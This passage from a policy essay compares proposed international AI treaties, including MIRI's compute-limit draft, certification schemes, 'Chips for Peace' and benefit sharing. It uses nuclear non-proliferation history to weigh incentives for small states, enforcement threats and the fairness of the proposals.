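Countries outside the nuclear treaty have not all been punished equally. In 2008, at American urging, the countries that control most nuclear exports exempted India from their ban on selling to states without full inspections. India therefore got civil nuclear trade without joining the treaty. Pakistan wanted similar treatment and didn't get it. An AI treaty's members might be just as lenient with a large trading partner.

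### The nuclear powers' unkept promise

The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts. But all five nuclear members are modernizing their weapons, China's arsenal is growing, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026. Many developing countries say the five have broken their side of the bargain.

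In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. The states that did join also stayed in the NPT, much as the countries that refused the OECD's tax deal kept negotiating elsewhere. But resentment has still made inspections harder to strengthen. Brazil has refused the IAEA's stronger inspections, partly on the ground that the nuclear powers haven't disarmed. If the leading AI powers broke their promises, poorer members might stay in the treaty but resist any tightening of it.

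### The Khan network in Dubai and Malaysia

Companies in member states also caused problems for the NPT. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium) from the Netherlands and used them in Pakistan's bomb programme. He and his associates later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They ran much of the trade through companies in Dubai, a port that handled huge volumes of goods with little scrutiny.

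One associate in Dubai ordered centrifuge parts for Libya from an engineering company in Malaysia. Malaysian police valued the contract at 13 million ringgit, then about $3.4 million. The company said it believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the police accepted this. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying the parts to Libya, and the network soon collapsed.

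Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, belonged to the NPT. Neither government had sold Khan permission, but neither had an export law strict enough to catch such parts. In 2004, the UN Security Council ordered all states to control such exports. The Emirates passed an export-control law in 2007, and Malaysia its Strategic Trade Act in 2010.

Both governments also wanted something from Washington. The Emirates signed a civil nuclear agreement with the United States in 2009, promised not to enrich uranium, and now have four power reactors. Malaysia passed its law shortly before its prime minister attended a nuclear security summit in Washington, and its recent permit rule for American AI chips is based on that law. The two states closed the gap, but it took them years, and they did so only after the network had collapsed.

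### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed draft of a strict AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its researchers believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every country, including the United States and China, ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Smaller runs above 10²² operations would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection.

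Members could normally buy AI chips, but sellers would normally have to refuse non-members. MIRI adds in a separate post that members could use the coalition's computing centres for socially useful work, and that richer members should give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. The treaty's regular budget would come from its Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

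A poor member would give up the chance to host a reckless developer, and it could also lose the chance to train a usable national model. By the estimate given earlier, Brazil or Mexico could train one for $10 million, which would rent 2,000 H100s for about 100 days. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, those chips would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, 17 times the limit. The largest run within the limit would cost about $560,000. Under the draft, anyone who exceeded the limit without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence. Officials could grant exceptions, for example for medical AI, but the United States or China could veto them.

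Leaving would also be expensive. A departing member would have to give a year's notice and then hand over or disable all its large chip clusters. Armenia, which is getting 50,000 chips, would lose about $1.25 billion in hardware at $25,000 a chip. The NPT has no such handover rule, and North Korea kept everything it had built.

Countries that stayed out could lose access to chips and face import bans on their AI services. If one of them seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment. Scher and colleagues note that the draft would still let outsiders rent supervised chips over the internet, though members could forbid this. If they didn't, a country with no data centres of its own would have little reason to join.

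MIRI expects small countries to be the most hesitant to join, because monitoring other countries would cost a lot relative to their economies and they have few intelligence services. It hopes the United States and China will pay for most of this work early on. The draft eases this burden by encouraging members to help monitor outsiders without requiring it. A country with no large clusters would also have little to inspect at home. For a would-be haven, the lost hosting fees would probably matter more than the cost of monitoring.

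### Certification and "Chips for Peace"

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose certifying countries instead. A new International AI Organization would check whether each country's laws met minimum safety standards and whether its regulators enforced them. The standards might require licences for training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which the MIRI draft would ban. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

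The proposal is modeled partly on air safety. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits governments, and countries can keep out airlines from states that fail. Under the AI proposal, a country too poor to run its own regulator could ask the new organization to monitor its companies, but would still be responsible for punishing them. After the aviation agency audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained local staff, and Kyrgyzstan fixed the problem the audit had found. But the EU, which had banned Kyrgyz airlines in 2006, kept its ban for years afterward. Trager and colleagues likewise expect that certification alone wouldn't guarantee access to chips.

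They also suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept buying from a haven would lose its own certificate. Otherwise, governments are usually tempted to leave punishing the haven to others, which is the weakness Barrett identified in treaties without a world enforcer. But Trager and colleagues warn that the system could unravel if a few large markets left. This is a serious risk, since the United States has already won its companies an exemption from the global minimum tax.

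*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes offering poorer countries more. Its title recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered help with civil nuclear power. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep chips and large-scale cloud computing from non-members that might undermine the rules. The countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute, and poorer members could choose among cheap access to models, computing power to run them, training and cash. Poorer members would also help write the terms from the start.

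O'Keefe would regulate only models dangerous enough to threaten global security. Brazil could therefore train its national model freely if tests found no such danger, which would make the treaty much easier for a developing country to accept. But the plan depends on regulators recognizing dangerous models in time. Scher and colleagues chose a limit on computing power because they think nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

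### What countries could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the choices in more detail. Rich countries and companies could share the means of building AI, such as chips, data and trained staff. They could also share access to finished models, or share the profits. To share profits, AI companies could promise in advance to give away part of any very large profits, or an international fund could buy shares in them and distribute the dividends.

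| Proposal | What a poor member would get | What it would give up | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, with MIRI's additions | Chips, supervised computing power, technical help | Large training runs, some research, its clusters if it left | The United States and China at first; richer members |
| Trager and colleagues | Market access, monitoring and help with regulation | Unlicensed frontier AI, trade with uncertified countries | The founding states, at least to set it up |
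| O'Keefe | A choice of AI access, computing power, training or cash | Unregulated frontier AI, free trade in chips | Countries that gain most from AI |
| Dennis and colleagues | Resources, access or money | Freedom from safety rules, if donors make the offer conditional | Governments and AI companies |

Cheap access to models could be worth a lot to a large country. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, which Dennis and colleagues calculate was 9% of India's monthly GDP per person and 17% of Ethiopia's. At $216 a year per person, free access for everyone in a country of 14 million would cost $3 billion, far more than the $200 million hosting fee in the earlier example. In a country of 400,000 it would cost only $86 million, so the government would do better to take the fee.

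Sharing benefits equally per person would therefore do least to attract the small states that earn the most from hosting. A treaty designed to bring in these havens would have to give them more per person than other countries, which larger countries might resent. Falling prices also make free access less valuable every year. Dennis and colleagues point out that some sharing may be redundant, because much of the world can already download capable models for free.

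### Whether rich countries would keep paying

The record of foreign aid is discouraging. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, but in 2023 only five of the 31 countries that Dennis and colleagues counted exceeded that target. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency, and several European governments cut their aid budgets.

Suppose a treaty promised $300 million a year to a government that could earn $200 million by hosting a forbidden project. If the government saw only a 60% chance of getting the money each year, the promise would be worth $180 million, and hosting would pay better. Dennis and colleagues warn that countries might also plan around the promised benefits and end up worse off if donors withdrew them. O'Keefe notes that arms-control bodies often struggle for money and that nuclear-era benefit programmes disappointed some people in the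 global South.

Rich countries do sometimes keep paying. They have contributed to the Montreal Protocol's fund for poorer members since 1991, because the ozone layer protects them too. An AI treaty would also protect its donors, which would give them a better reason to pay than they have with ordinary aid. But its benefits would be harder to verify. Montreal donors could see that a refrigerator factory had changed its chemicals, whereas donors to an AI treaty could never be sure that a small state would have hosted a dangerous project without the payments. After ten years without an incident, a finance minister might well question whether the payments were necessary.

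### The danger in sharing, and in being cut off

India's 1974 nuclear test illustrates the risk of sharing technology. O'Keefe worries that a country could accept chips or model weights as benefits of the treaty, then leave and keep them. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing technology could make a race worse, because a country that had been too far behind to compete might decide it could now win.

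Donors could reduce the danger by sharing things they can take back, such as access to a model on their own servers. But a government that came to depend on it for clinics and schools would be vulnerable to pressure from whoever controlled the servers. Dennis and colleagues list such pressure among their main objections to benefit sharing. A country that held the model's weights would have more independence, but donors couldn't take the weights back. Cash largely avoids both problems, because it doesn't directly hand over a dangerous technology and a country can save it. It also suits a small state whose main reason for hosting is money.

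Under the MIRI plan, members could use supervised computing power to run existing models but not to train large new ones. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models couldn't obviously speed up superintelligence research by much. Models have improved greatly since then, so inspectors might now have to check what members use them for. These checks would make the arrangement more intrusive and probably reduce its benefit to members.

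### Whether threats would keep countries in

Threats to cut off trade and chips can work, as Malaysia's response to the American chip rules suggests. Military threats are more likely to backfire. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for their enforcement rules. Iran, an NPT member, suspended cooperation with the IAEA the next month. The strikes had damaged its equipment, but inspectors then had less chance of finding out what was left.

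Under the MIRI draft, any member could attack a suspected project if it had credible evidence and considered force necessary. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so it apparently couldn't condemn an American or Chinese attack unless the attacker agreed. A government worried about its sovereignty might reasonably refuse to sign, even if it didn't want to host dangerous AI.

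Countries also need to believe that obeying will protect them. Libya, one of Khan's customers, gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, and Western governments lifted most of their sanctions. In 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader. North Korean officials have cited Libya as proof that disarming is a mistake.

### Locking in the leaders' advantage

India's old complaint about the NPT would apply to some of these proposals. When a halt took effect, American and Chinese companies would keep the world's best models. Under the MIRI draft, other members could use those models only if the owners granted access, and could buy chip-making equipment only with the consent of both the United States and China. The draft would also restrict research into better chips and training methods, leaving countries that were behind with few legal ways to catch up.

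The draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the leaders would have to stop training larger models too. Without a treaty, the gap between the leaders and other countries might keep growing. O'Keefe thinks the first countries to develop advanced AI could take an outsized share of its benefits and make it harder for others to catch up. A poor country might therefore prefer a halt, even one that left it behind, to a race that widened the gap.

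The unequal control is harder to defend. Trager and colleagues would give the states with the most advanced AI a greater say, because those states might not join otherwise, but would also reserve places for less advanced states. Scher and colleagues leave open who else might join the Council, but at the start only the United States and China could change the treaty. Other members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but could not vote on the rules they had to obey.
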